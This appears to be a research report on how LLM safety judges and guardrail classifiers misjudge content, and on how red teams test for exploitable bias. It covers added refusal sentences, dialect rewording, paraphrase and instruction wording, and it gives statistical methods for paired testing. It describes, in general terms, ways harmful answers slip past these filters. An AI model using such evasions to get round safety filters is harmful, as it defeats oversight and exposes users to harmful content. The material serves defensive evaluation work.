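*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four fine-tuned guardrails, which it also calls judges, agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were consistently wrong about them. Agreement within a panel of judges is therefore weak evidence that its verdict is right.

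### Newer judges

The effect of apologies has persisted in at least some newer judges. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight judges, including Llama Guard 4, models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude families, and a simple keyword matcher. The judges assessed single answers, first in their original form and then with added text that didn't change the content. Two annotators examined 100 changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors. In some, the judge now passed a harmful answer, and in others it now called a refusal harmful. One of the eight judges never changed its verdict.

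Gao found larger effects in three small open models. Adding a refusal sentence in front of a harmful answer reversed between 39 and 88 percent of their correct verdicts, though the 88 percent figure is based on only 16 answers. When two annotators checked 80 of the answers that had evaded a judge, the added refusal also misled one of them in two cases.

Neither study repeated Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparisons, and Gao tested no commercial models. Only two of the checked cases in *Style Over Substance* came from Claude, but the sample wasn't random, so it doesn't show how often each judge failed. It is still unclear how much an apology affects the strongest current judges.

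### The wording of the judge's instructions

Judges also react to how the developer words their instructions. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B to judge 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some with injections hidden in outside content, such as emails. The prompts stayed the same while the instructions changed:

| Instructions | Injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions without examples | 11.0% | 1.4% |
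| Instructions that name this type of injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Instructions with three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Instructions that cast the judge as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the type of injection doubled the detection rate and reduced false alarms, so the judge got better at telling attacks from harmless text. The security analyst wording mostly made the judge flag more of everything, including 91.1 percent of harmless emails from BIPIA, which also supplied some of the injections. A tester who reported only the detection rate would have chosen the security analyst wording, even though it was useless for email.

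This is one small model, but other judges are sensitive to wording too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that instructions with the same meaning produced different rates of "harmful" verdicts. For example, prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" had consistently higher rates than prompts that called it an "expert in AI safety assessment". The study had no human labels, so it can't show which wording was more accurate.

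A policy's layout can also affect a judge's verdicts, even when the policy's meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that moving a policy's exceptions to the front without changing them reversed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond those that changed between identical runs, though GPT-5.4-mini was barely affected. Alloula and colleagues found that judges also often keep their verdicts when a policy's meaning changes.

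An attacker can't directly exploit a judge's sensitivity to its instructions. The instructions are the same for every input, and the developer can compare several versions on labeled data before launch. But an attacker can change the text that the judge assesses, even after the developer has finished testing.

A judge's instructions affect how strongly it reacts to form. *Style Over Substance* tested GPT-4o-mini with two sets of instructions. With general instructions, adding a refusal before a harmful answer changed 19.9 percent of the judge's verdicts. With instructions to ignore tone and disclaimers and assess only harmful content that someone could act on, the same refusal changed only 1.7 percent. The general instructions had warned that a refusal followed by practical detail is unsafe, so a warning alone didn't prevent the bias. A developer who rewords a judge's instructions should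 repeat the paired tests, since the new wording may change both its average accuracy and its biases.

### Harmful answers that pass the filter

When a service uses a biased judge as a filter, harmful answers reach the user if they have a form the judge mistakes for safety. Attackers have some control over that form because users can influence how a chatbot phrases its answers.

Gao's results show how much detection can fall. The test used 596 chatbot answers, 270 of which human annotators had labeled harmful. The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned guardrail, and the other three are general models used as judges. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's published rates. The attack success rate is the share of all 596 answers that each judge classified as harmful, which is what a researcher would report after using that judge to score attacks.

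| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Caught with a refusal sentence added | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 1% | 3% |

One added sentence let about a quarter of all harmful answers past Phi-3.5-mini. The two Qwen judges were poor filters even without it. Gao didn't tune the instructions given to the judges, and Fomin's results suggest that better wording could have raised the judges' detection rates.

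The refusal sentence hardly affected the HarmBench classifier, but the classifier flagged about 16 percent of the harmless answers, compared with about 1 percent for the Qwen judges. An attacker with access to its weights also evaded it in 21 of 30 cases.

### Red-team results that depend on the judge

When researchers use a biased judge to score a red-team exercise, it misstates the attack success rate rather than letting attacks through. In Gao's data, the same answers would give a success rate of 3 to 53 percent, depending on the judge.

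Researchers can correct such a rate if they know how the judge performs on similar answers with human labels:

true rate = reported rate × precision / detection rate

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision alone. For the HarmBench classifier, whose precision is 83.5 percent, this lowers the reported 53 percent to 44 percent, close to the annotators' 45 percent. For Phi-3.5-mini, it lowers 36 percent to 29 percent, which is further from the truth because that judge's main problem is missed attacks. Gao acknowledges that the shorter formula doesn't correct for them.

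Even the full correction fails when the judge's error rates differ between the systems being compared. Suppose one chatbot often apologises before it complies with a harmful request and another complies without apologising. A judge that favours apologies would miss more of the first chatbot's failures and rate it safer, even if both failed equally often.

The choice of judge can reverse a safety ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64 and 36 percent, respectively. The eight judges in *Style Over Substance* also disagreed about which chatbot was the safest. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) found in experiments with small models that the reported success rate can depend more on the judge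 than on the attack.

Stronger judges disagree too. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude and Gemini assess the psychological safety of the same chatbot conversations. Claude found failures in 30.8 percent of the replies to users in crisis, while Gemini found them in 9.7 percent. Gemini also scored answers from its own model family 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. General leniency, rather than favouritism, probably explains most of that gap, because Gemini's scores were about 0.7 points higher across all the answers. Disagreement may also depend on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on open harms such as violence than on financial advice.

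False alarms inflate success rates most when an attack makes many attempts, because researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting answers. If a judge wrongly flags a share a of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

1 − (1 − a)^N

With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent and 1,000 attempts per request, the chance of at least one false alarm on a request is 63 percent. A chatbot that never produced anything harmful would therefore appear to fail on nearly two thirds of the requests.

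In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human annotators labeled 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 of them (22 percent) harmful. In one comparison, an attack that relied on many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision.

In the same study, the four guardrails did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. They might do better on ordinary traffic, because the selection left out every answer the first judge had labeled safe, including most plain refusals. For the same reason, we can't tell from the study how many successful attacks the first judge missed.

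## How red teams test for exploitable bias

To show that a bias is exploitable, a red team has to find a feature that lowers a classifier's detection rate without making harmful texts less harmful. The team first lists features that shouldn't affect the verdict, builds texts that vary them, checks that the harmful texts are still harmful, and runs the classifier on them all. It then works out whether chance could explain the result and repeats the test on fresh texts. Finally, it reports the results to the developer and keeps the texts to run again after every change to the classifier.

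### Choosing the features

Testers should write down the features before looking at any results. Any set of missed requests shares something by chance, such as a repeated word or an unusual length, so a team that looks for patterns afterwards will usually find one.

Some ideas for tests come from audits of training data, like the one in which Feng and colleagues found that nearly all refusals were labelled "unharmful". Others come from people who deal with classifiers' mistakes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations whose work relates to online hate. Several were concerned that moderation systems flagged posts that quoted a hateful remark to criticise it. This concern led to two of the tests in *HateCheck*, the researchers' collection of short texts for finding weaknesses in hate speech classifiers.

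*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, recommends starting with the harm a failure could cause and working backwards to how someone could cause it. By that standard, a dialect that slightly lowers detection of weapons requests deserves attention before one that greatly lowers detection of mild insults. The team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches someone who wasn't trying to get it.

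### Paired tests and matched controls

For a paired test, the team needs clearly harmful texts and a variant of each that differs in one feature. It runs all the texts through the classifier and counts the pairs in which the classifier catches both, neither, or only one. The same procedure on harmless texts measures false alarms.

Almost any edit can shift a classifier's score a little, so the team also needs a control, which is a second variant with a change of similar size but without the suspected feature. For their test of trigger words, Li and colleagues designed three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word inserted, and one with a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. A defence that relies on trigger words should show this pattern:

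P(reject | trigger word) ≫ P(reject | original) ≈ P(reject | neutral term)

If the neutral term raised the rejection rate as well, the defence would be reacting to any inserted word.

A dialect changes too much of a sentence for a single neutral word to match it, so Kim and colleagues used random typos, matched to each dialect version by distance in CLIP's representation. They averaged the results over five sets of typos so that one typo in an important word wouldn't determine the outcome.

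A control matches the variant only on the measure the testers chose. Two versions of a prompt that are equally far from the original when measured with CLIP may be at quite different distances for NSFW-T, the filter with the largest dialect effect, because it is built on a different language model.

Paired tests also can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to vary. Testing one feature at a time misses pairs of features that lower detection only in combination.

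### Checking that the variants are still harmful

A variant that the classifier misses counts as evasion only if it is still harmful. The best check is to have several fluent people read each variant without knowing the classifier's verdict. This is expensive, so many teams rely on language models to write the variants, check them, or both.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the quality of test texts can suffer in *SEAHateCheck*, a set of tests for hate speech classifiers in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Some texts came from templates that native speakers had translated or corrected, and a language model wrote the others. Three native speakers rated each checked text. Ng and colleagues kept 13,579 of 16,415 template texts (83 percent), and 72 percent of a sample of 400 model-written texts met their standard.

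The model-written texts often tested the wrong thing. On average, annotators judged that 47 percent of the Indonesian texts and 70 percent of the Thai ones matched the kind of case in the model's instructions. Ng and colleagues describe this match as part of their quality standard, but that can't be right for Indonesian, because they report that 72 percent of the texts met the standard, more than the share that matched. The share of usable texts is therefore probably lower than they report.

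Even when a machine-made dialect variant keeps the original meaning, it may be something no speaker would write. A classifier's reaction to it would then be weak evidence of how the classifier reacts to real speakers. That reaction could still matter for security, since an attacker can use the same language model to write the same artificial dialect.

The check can be biased too. As the previous section showed, an LLM judge may mistake a text's form for safety. If a team uses a judge to discard variants that have become harmless, and the judge has the same blind spot as the classifier, it will discard the variants that the classifier wrongly passes, and the results won't show the bias. Kim and colleagues scored their back-translations rather than the dialect prompts, so a scorer's bias against dialect couldn't affect the comparison. They also had the model that compared content judge each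 pair twice, once in each order, and counted the content as unchanged only if both answers agreed.

Language models also refuse to handle some of the worst material. Kim and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-5.4 had translated into all five dialects. Every model they tried refused to translate back 13 dialect prompts, all from the most extreme sexual or illegal categories. A test built this way may therefore contain too few of the requests that a service most needs to block.

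### Running the test and counting the pairs

*AI security testing*, a guide from the OWASP AI Exchange security community, recommends using the same model versions, prompts and configuration as in production, and sending each text through the whole system, including its filters. It also recommends running the test several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input. If a judge's verdicts vary between identical runs, the team needs to know how many change before it attributes a difference to the feature it is testing.

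Suppose a team tests 1,000 harmful pairs and gets these results:

| | Variant caught | Variant missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form caught | 700 | 50 |
| Plain form missed | 20 | 230 |

The classifier catches 750 of the plain texts and 720 of the variants, so detection falls from 75 to 72 percent. The 930 pairs with the same verdict on both forms don't help to decide whether the drop is real. If the feature had no effect, each of the other 70 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the expected split would be 35 to 35. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

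(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 900 / 70 ≈ 12.9

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests, so p is below 0.001.

A tester who ignored the pairing and treated the 750 and the 720 as results from two unrelated samples would get a p-value of about 0.13 and might conclude that the feature had no effect. Some requests are much easier to catch than others, and this variation hides a small effect unless the tester compares each request with its own variant.

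Even a small effect can have a small p-value. Here the drop is 3 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.6). An attacker who can try both forms of a request gains a little more than the drop, because only one form has to pass. In this example, 250 requests pass in the plain form, and 300 pass in at least one form.

When few pairs have different verdicts, McNemar's formula becomes unreliable, so testers calculate the exact probability, as they would for coin tosses. Kim and colleagues did this whenever there were fewer than 25 such pairs. Ten coin tosses produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11 percent of the time, so that split among ten pairs is weak evidence of bias.

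The result also depends on the quality of the variants. Suppose 30 of the 50 variants that got through had lost their harmful meaning. The classifier would have been right to pass them, and without those pairs the split would be 20 to 20. Faults in only 3 percent of the variants could therefore produce the whole effect if they all fell among those 50. By comparison, 28 percent of the model-written texts that Ng and colleagues checked fell short of their standard. Before reporting a bias, the team should have people reread all 70 pairs. Checking only the 50 would distort the result by removing faulty pairs from only one side.

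### Many comparisons and few independent texts

Red teams usually test more than one feature. If a team tests 20 features that have no effect and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here. The p-value in the worked example is about 0.0003, which is below that cutoff.

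Kim and colleagues made 30 comparisons in their main test of text filters, covering three filters, five dialects and two error rates. Chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. They found 22, and 21 of those were below 0.001, which meets the cutoff of 0.0017 corrected for 30 comparisons. The remaining result, a rise of 1.6 points in NSFW-T's detection rate for Jamaican English, may not meet that cutoff.

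A large number of texts can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the first version of HateCheck, 3,495 of the 3,901 texts came from only 460 templates, which Röttger and colleagues filled with the names of seven groups or with slurs. A classifier that misreads one sentence about immigrants will often misread the same sentence about women, so the second error adds little evidence. McNemar's test assumes the two errors are independent, so its p-value is too small. A tester can avoid this by treating each template as one case.

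The team then repeats the test on new requests, because variants of the old ones would share their peculiarities. For the same reason, Kim and colleagues kept all six versions of each prompt in the same set when they divided their prompts to train and test a filter. Repeating the test matters most when the team picked a feature because it had the largest effect in the first test, since luck probably contributed to that effect.

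Red teams can also automate the search for weak spots. Microsoft's red team uses a tool called PyRIT to generate variations of a prompt and score the results, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say it lets the team cover far more risks than manual testing could. But a search that keeps whatever lowers a classifier's score will also keep texts that have lost their meaning and texts that passed by luck, so its findings also need a paired test on new requests.

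### Functional test suites

A paired test requires testers to already suspect a particular weakness. With a functional test suite, they can check for many possible weaknesses at once. They sort short texts into types, such as threats, slurs and criticism of hate speech, and measure the classifier's accuracy on each type. HateCheck, an early suite for hate speech, has 18 types of hateful text and 11 types of harmless text that resembles it. Röttger and colleagues wrote each harmless text by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as replacing "hate" with "love".

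Five people labeled each text in HateCheck. Röttger and colleagues removed the 22 texts on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with all other texts made from the same templates. This left 3,728 texts.

The table shows accuracy on six of the types. Perspective and SiftNinja are commercial classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020. The other three are language models, with accuracies calculated from the error rates in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025).

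| Type of text | Perspective | SiftNinja | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: slurs | 66.0% | 50.0% | 94.8% | 61.0% | 82.0% |
| Hateful: implied insults | 85.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% | 57.6% | 71.1% |
| Harmless: criticism that quotes hate | 15.6% | 79.8% | 6.3% | 23.4% | 15.2% |
| Harmless: criticism that refers to hate | 18.4% | 79.4% | 19.5% | 57.9% | 31.1% |
| Not hate speech: abuse of an individual | 84.6% | 100.0% | 38.0% | 66.4% | 55.6% |
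| Not hate speech: abuse of other groups, such as a profession | 62.9% | 98.4% | 41.1% | 80.1% | 45.8% |

SiftNinja did best on the last four types because it flagged very little, and it missed more than 95 percent of direct threats. Llama-3 missed few texts of the first two types but wrongly flagged nearly all the criticism that quotes hate. A single accuracy figure would obscure this difference because about 69 percent of HateCheck's texts are hateful, so a classifier that flagged everything would be about 69 percent accurate.

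Only the misses matter to an attacker. Mistral missed 42 percent of the implied insults and 39 percent of the slurs, so an attacker would have gained little by avoiding slurs. SiftNinja missed all of the implied insults and half of the slurs, so its detection depended far more on whether the text contained a slur.

Later suites extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. On SEAHateCheck, which covers four languages, classifiers still did worst on criticism that quotes or refers to hate.

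A good score on a suite is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a suite tests only for weaknesses that its designers expected and could label with confidence. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. Their test texts average fewer than nine words, while a guardrail may have to read a long conversation. SEAHateCheck has no dedicated tests for sentences that mix two languages, although Ng and colleagues note that such mixing is common in Southeast Asia and that people often use it to evade detection.

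### Slices of real traffic

Another method uses real requests. The team divides a sample of traffic by language, topic, length or some other feature, has people label it, and compares the classifier's error rates between the groups. Testers don't have to imitate a dialect, and the sample includes wording they wouldn't have thought of.

Testing is difficult mainly because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 requests in the report's first example are in one dialect, and 20 of those are harmful. If the classifier catches 15, its detection rate for that dialect is 75 percent, compared with 90 percent overall. But with only 20 harmful requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent, so the classifier may do no worse on this dialect than on average.

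The team would also have to find the five misses among about 1,965 requests that passed. Labeling 500 of those at random would turn up about one miss on average. Reviewers can save time by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold, but a strong bias may push harmful requests far below it. False alarms are much easier to measure, because reviewers only need to label the requests the classifier flagged.

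Slices also differ in content, as the tweets in the 2019 dialect studies did, so a gap between them is a reason to run a paired test. Attackers may still find a weakness when there is no gap, because one that nobody has exploited yet may hardly appear in past traffic.

### Testers who know the language or the subject

Some harms are recognizable only to people with the relevant knowledge. Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, tested guardrails for chatbots that advise refugees, and *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gives the example of a chatbot that might advise a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy. A generic safety policy would allow this seemingly helpful advice, but it could expose the person to arrest or persecution.

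Mozilla.ai's work began with people who knew both the languages and the setting. In *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, Pakzad (2026) describes how native speakers scored chatbot answers to 120 pairs of refugee and asylum scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. These speakers came from a translators' network that also documents and appeals asylum denials caused by machine translation errors (Respond Crisis Translation, *Lost in AI mistranslation*). Recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, became rules in guardrail policies that Mozilla.ai wrote in English and Farsi.

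The guardrail test used 30 questions in English and the same 30 in Farsi. Three chatbots answered all of them, and three guardrails scored each of the 180 answers twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. In this paired test, only the policy's language differed between the two scorings. A guardrail called Glider changed its score by at least 2 points on a 5-point scale for 78 answers (43 percent). GPT-5-nano, which gave only pass or fail verdicts, changed about 27 of them (15 percent), and a guardrail called FlowJudge made 2-point changes to only three.

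Glider scored each answer only once per policy, so some of the changes in its verdicts may be random. GPT-5-nano's figure is an average over three runs, but a better baseline would be how often its verdict changes between runs with the same policy.

Human scores suggest that FlowJudge is biased, although it looks almost unbiased on this measure. A Farsi-speaking author rated Mistral Small's answers at 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge scored the Farsi answers slightly higher than the English ones, overrating the Farsi answers by 1.18 points and the English answers by 0.43. It gave nearly everything a high score, so its verdicts under the two policies had little room to differ. Equal verdicts were also the wrong target, because the chatbot wrote a separate answer in each language and the Farsi answers were worse.

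Only one person provided the human scores, so nobody knows how much another Farsi speaker would have disagreed. Expert testing can uncover a harm that no existing test covers, but it usually produces too few cases to estimate an error rate, and the results depend on who took part. Bullwinkel and colleagues still consider people essential. They find LLM judges useful for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where their team has relied on specialists.

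Even a fluent reader can't settle some questions from the text alone, such as whether an organisation that a chatbot recommends exists. At a conference session in June 2026, 35 participants compared judges that could use tools such as web search with judges that couldn't. Pakzad reports that the two gave the same verdict 90 percent of the time, though in one case a search exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed.

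### Reporting and retesting

At Microsoft, the red team finds the problems and the product teams fix them, so a report has to let someone else reproduce the failure. OWASP AI Exchange recommends reporting the steps and how often they worked, since a single pass or fail can mislead when a system's answers vary. It also treats untested areas as findings. For a bias test, this would mean naming the languages, dialects and kinds of harm that the team didn't test. If a report doesn't mention Tagalog, a developer may assume the classifier works in it.

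A public report can also help attackers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They withheld the images but published their dialect prompts, arguing that the weaknesses affect whole communities and that disclosure does more good than harm.

After a fix, the team runs its texts again to check whether the bias is gone and whether anything else has become worse. In a study by Ng and colleagues, training Google's Gemma model on labeled hate speech in several languages raised its F1 score from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish but lowered it from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin, a drop that retesting only in Singlish would have missed.

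The red team should withhold some of its texts from the developer. If the developer trains the classifier on all of them, it may pass the test by learning those particular sentences while keeping the bias. OWASP AI Exchange advises repeating tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and reconsidering the choice of attacks each time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also recommend several rounds of testing and repair, because a repair can introduce new risks.

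## What bias findings say about adversarial robustness

A bias audit measures a classifier's errors on texts that testers chose, while an attacker can keep trying until a text gets through. An audit can therefore show that a classifier is easy to evade, but a good result doesn't rule this out.

### Three kinds of error

Let x be a harmful text, and let f(x) be 1 if the classifier flags it and 0 if it doesn't. The average error is the ordinary miss rate, or one minus the detection rate:

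E_average = P(f(x) = 0)

The worst-group error is the miss rate in the group g, such as a dialect, where the classifier misses the most:

E_group = maximum over g of P(f(x) = 0 | x in g)

The adversarial error is the share of harmful inputs for which some meaning-preserving change escapes detection. If A(x) is the set of all texts with the same harmful meaning as x, including x itself, then

E_adversarial = P(f(x′) = 0 for at least one x′ in A(x))

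The average error can't be larger than the worst-group error or the adversarial error. Which of those two is larger depends on how the groups are defined. An attacker can rewrite almost any request in another dialect, so the adversarial error is at least as high as the miss rate on the rewritten requests. But if the groups are topics, the worst-group error can be higher than the adversarial error, because an attacker can't turn a request about weapons into one about fraud and still get the same information.

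An audit tries only some of the texts in A(x), and every harmful variant that gets past the classifier in the audit also counts toward the adversarial error. Apart from sampling error, the share of requests with at least one miss in the audit is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial error, provided the variants are still harmful.

### An example with three variants

Suppose a red team writes every harmful request in three forms, and the classifier detects 90, 85 and 80 percent of them. It misses 10 percent of the requests in the first form, 15 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. How many requests get through in at least one form depends on how much these misses overlap:

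| How the misses overlap | Caught in all three forms | Missed in at least one form |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 80% | 20% |
| As if independent | 61% | 39% |
| Not at all | 55% | 45% |

An attacker who can try all three forms would succeed with 20 to 45 percent of the requests, although the average miss rate is only 15 percent. The three detection rates alone don't determine the exact figure. The red team can calculate it from the verdicts on each request, so it should report the share of requests caught in every form.

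Adding more forms can lower the share of requests that the classifier catches in every form, but not raise it. If the classifier detected each of ten forms 90 percent of the time and its misses were independent, it would catch only 35 percent of requests in all ten. Real misses overlap more because some requests are easy to catch in any wording.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured something similar for six guardrails that assess chatbot answers. A small language model paraphrased each answer and discarded the paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. Among answers that a guardrail had confidently rated unsafe, 36 to 75 percent had at least one remaining paraphrase that changed the verdict. The share was below 1 percent among answers confidently rated safe.

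The groups are based on the guardrails' own scores rather than human labels, so these rates are not estimates of adversarial error. Some answers rated unsafe may have been harmless, in which case a changed verdict corrected a false alarm. This could also explain why the two groups differ so much. If nearly all the answers were harmless, many of the unsafe ratings would be due to wording that happened to trigger the guardrail, which a paraphrase would remove. Several of the rates are simple fractions, such as 50, 60 and 75 percent, which suggests that few answers were rated unsafe.

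Faulty paraphrases could inflate these rates too. If each answer had ten paraphrases and 5 percent of all paraphrases changed the meaning, about 40 percent of answers would have at least one faulty paraphrase.

### Equal accuracy and unequal margins

Two groups can have the same detection rate and still differ in how easily an attacker can evade the classifier. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this difference robustness bias. It depends on d(x), the distance from an input x to the decision boundary, where the classifier's verdict changes. For a group G and an attacker who can move an input by a distance of at most τ, the robustness bias is

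RB(G, τ) = |P(d(x) > τ | x in G) − P(d(x) > τ | x not in G)|

where both probabilities cover only inputs that the classifier gets right. In a constructed example, a classifier is 100 percent accurate on two groups, but an attacker can change its verdict on 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. A different boundary is just as accurate and leaves 30 percent of each group open to attack. A test of accuracy would not distinguish the two classifiers.

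Nanda and colleagues' experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used image classifiers from 2020 and earlier. On a set of face photographs, every trained model tended to be less robust for people labeled Black and for people aged 40 to 60. For some other groups, robustness varied from model to model, so the differences came partly from the data and partly from what each model had learned.

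Texts have no obvious distance between them, but a classifier's score gives a rough idea of the margin. Suppose a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 detects 90 percent of harmful requests in each of two languages. The requests it catches score about 0.99 in the first language and about 0.6 in the second. A rewording that lowers the log-odds by 1 would reduce these scores to 0.97 and 0.36, so only the requests in the second language would evade detection. Testers who have access to scores should therefore compare them between groups even when the detection rates are equal. A high score does not guarantee safety, though, because a different rewording may lower it much further.

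There is less evidence of robustness bias in text classifiers. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked four small toxicity classifiers by replacing words, using full access to the models. The attack succeeded on 33 to 69 percent of the texts. They also report that accuracy fell almost to zero, but given those success rates, this can only refer to texts on which the attack had already succeeded.

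Many of those successes were false positives rather than evasions. One test set contained 583 toxic comments and 6,817 harmless ones, and the attack succeeded on 5,026 of the 7,400 against one of the models. At most 583 of these successes could be evasions, so at least 4,443, or 88 percent, were harmless comments that the model wrongly flagged after the change.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that some groups are more vulnerable than others, but their figures by group measure how well a repair worked, not how often attacks succeeded. They switched off the two parts of each model that contributed most to the attack's success, then measured how much accuracy recovered. For one model, it recovered by 49.7 percentage points on comments about Black people and 90.0 points on comments about Hindus. A direct test would take groups with equal detection rates, reword each group's requests in the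 same ways, and compare how many requests the classifier still caught in every form.

### When fairness and robustness conflict

Reducing the differences in error rates between groups can make a classifier more vulnerable to attackers. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* for a very simple classifier, which assigns each input a single number and flags the input if that number is above a threshold θ.

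Applied to a guardrail, the proof assumes that harmless and harmful texts are equally common and that the scores in each class follow a normal distribution. Harmless texts have a mean score of μ₀ and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful texts have a higher mean, μ₁, and a larger standard deviation, K. An attacker can move any score by up to ε. The theorem compares three thresholds. The fair one gives both classes the same error rate, the natural one minimises ordinary errors, and the robust one minimises errors under attack. Their order is

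θ_fair ≤ θ_natural ≤ θ_robust, where θ_fair = μ₀ + (μ₁ − μ₀) / (K + 1)

This holds if ε is no more than half the distance between the means, and if K is greater than 1 but no greater than the smaller of these two values:

exp((μ₁ − μ₀ − 2ε)² / 2) and (μ₁ − μ₀)/ε − 1

Under these conditions, total error under attack is highest at the fair threshold and lowest at the robust threshold. The more varied class has more errors at the natural threshold, so equalising the error rates means moving the threshold toward the less varied class. Scores in that class cluster near its mean, so the move leaves more texts just on the correct side of the threshold, where a small shift in score can change the verdict.

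The table applies Tran and colleagues' formulas to an example with means of 0 and 4, K = 2 and ε = 0.5.

| Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed under attack | Harmless flagged under attack | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair (1.33) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Natural (1.66) | 12.1% | 4.8% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| Robust (1.92) | 14.9% | 2.8% | 21.5% | 7.8% | 14.6% |

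The fair threshold has the highest average error under attack, as the theorem predicts. But it also misses the fewest harmful texts, which are the only ones that matter to someone trying to evade a guardrail. The two results differ because the average also includes attempts to make harmless texts look harmful. If the harmful class were the less varied one, fairness would conflict with robustness to evasion too, and the fair threshold would miss 20.2 percent of harmful texts under attack, compared with 7.8 percent for the robust threshold.

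The proof also treats the two classes as the groups to be treated equally, so fairness means that the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover equal detection rates across dialects. Tran and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of faces, clothing and everyday objects. Training for fairness reduced the average distance to the decision boundary, and in one experiment it increased boundary errors (correct verdicts that a small change could reverse) by up to 9 percent. Like Nanda and colleagues' work, these are older experiments on image models.

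*Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021), a study of text classifiers, found the opposite. It trained classifiers to keep their verdicts when someone swaps one word for another. In several tasks, this training improved fairness on gender and sexual orientation more than methods designed to reduce bias did. Combining the two worked best.

The two results are compatible because the classifiers became fairer in different ways. Moving a threshold to equalise errors can leave more texts close to it. Making a classifier ignore an irrelevant word removes a source of unfairness and stops attackers from exploiting that word. Most of the biases in this report involve reliance on irrelevant words, so repairing them should usually improve robustness.

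### Familiar attacks and new ones

A guardrail may handle well-known attacks much better than new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, but it was right on 91.0 percent of the public prompts and only 33.8 percent of the new ones.

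Accuracy is a poor basis for comparing the two sets because their shares of harmless prompts differ. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless chat messages, which most guardrails pass correctly, while only ten of the new prompts are harmless. The table's last two columns give detection rates calculated from Young's totals. They are ranges because those totals combine the ten harmless new prompts with the 135 harmful ones.

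| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

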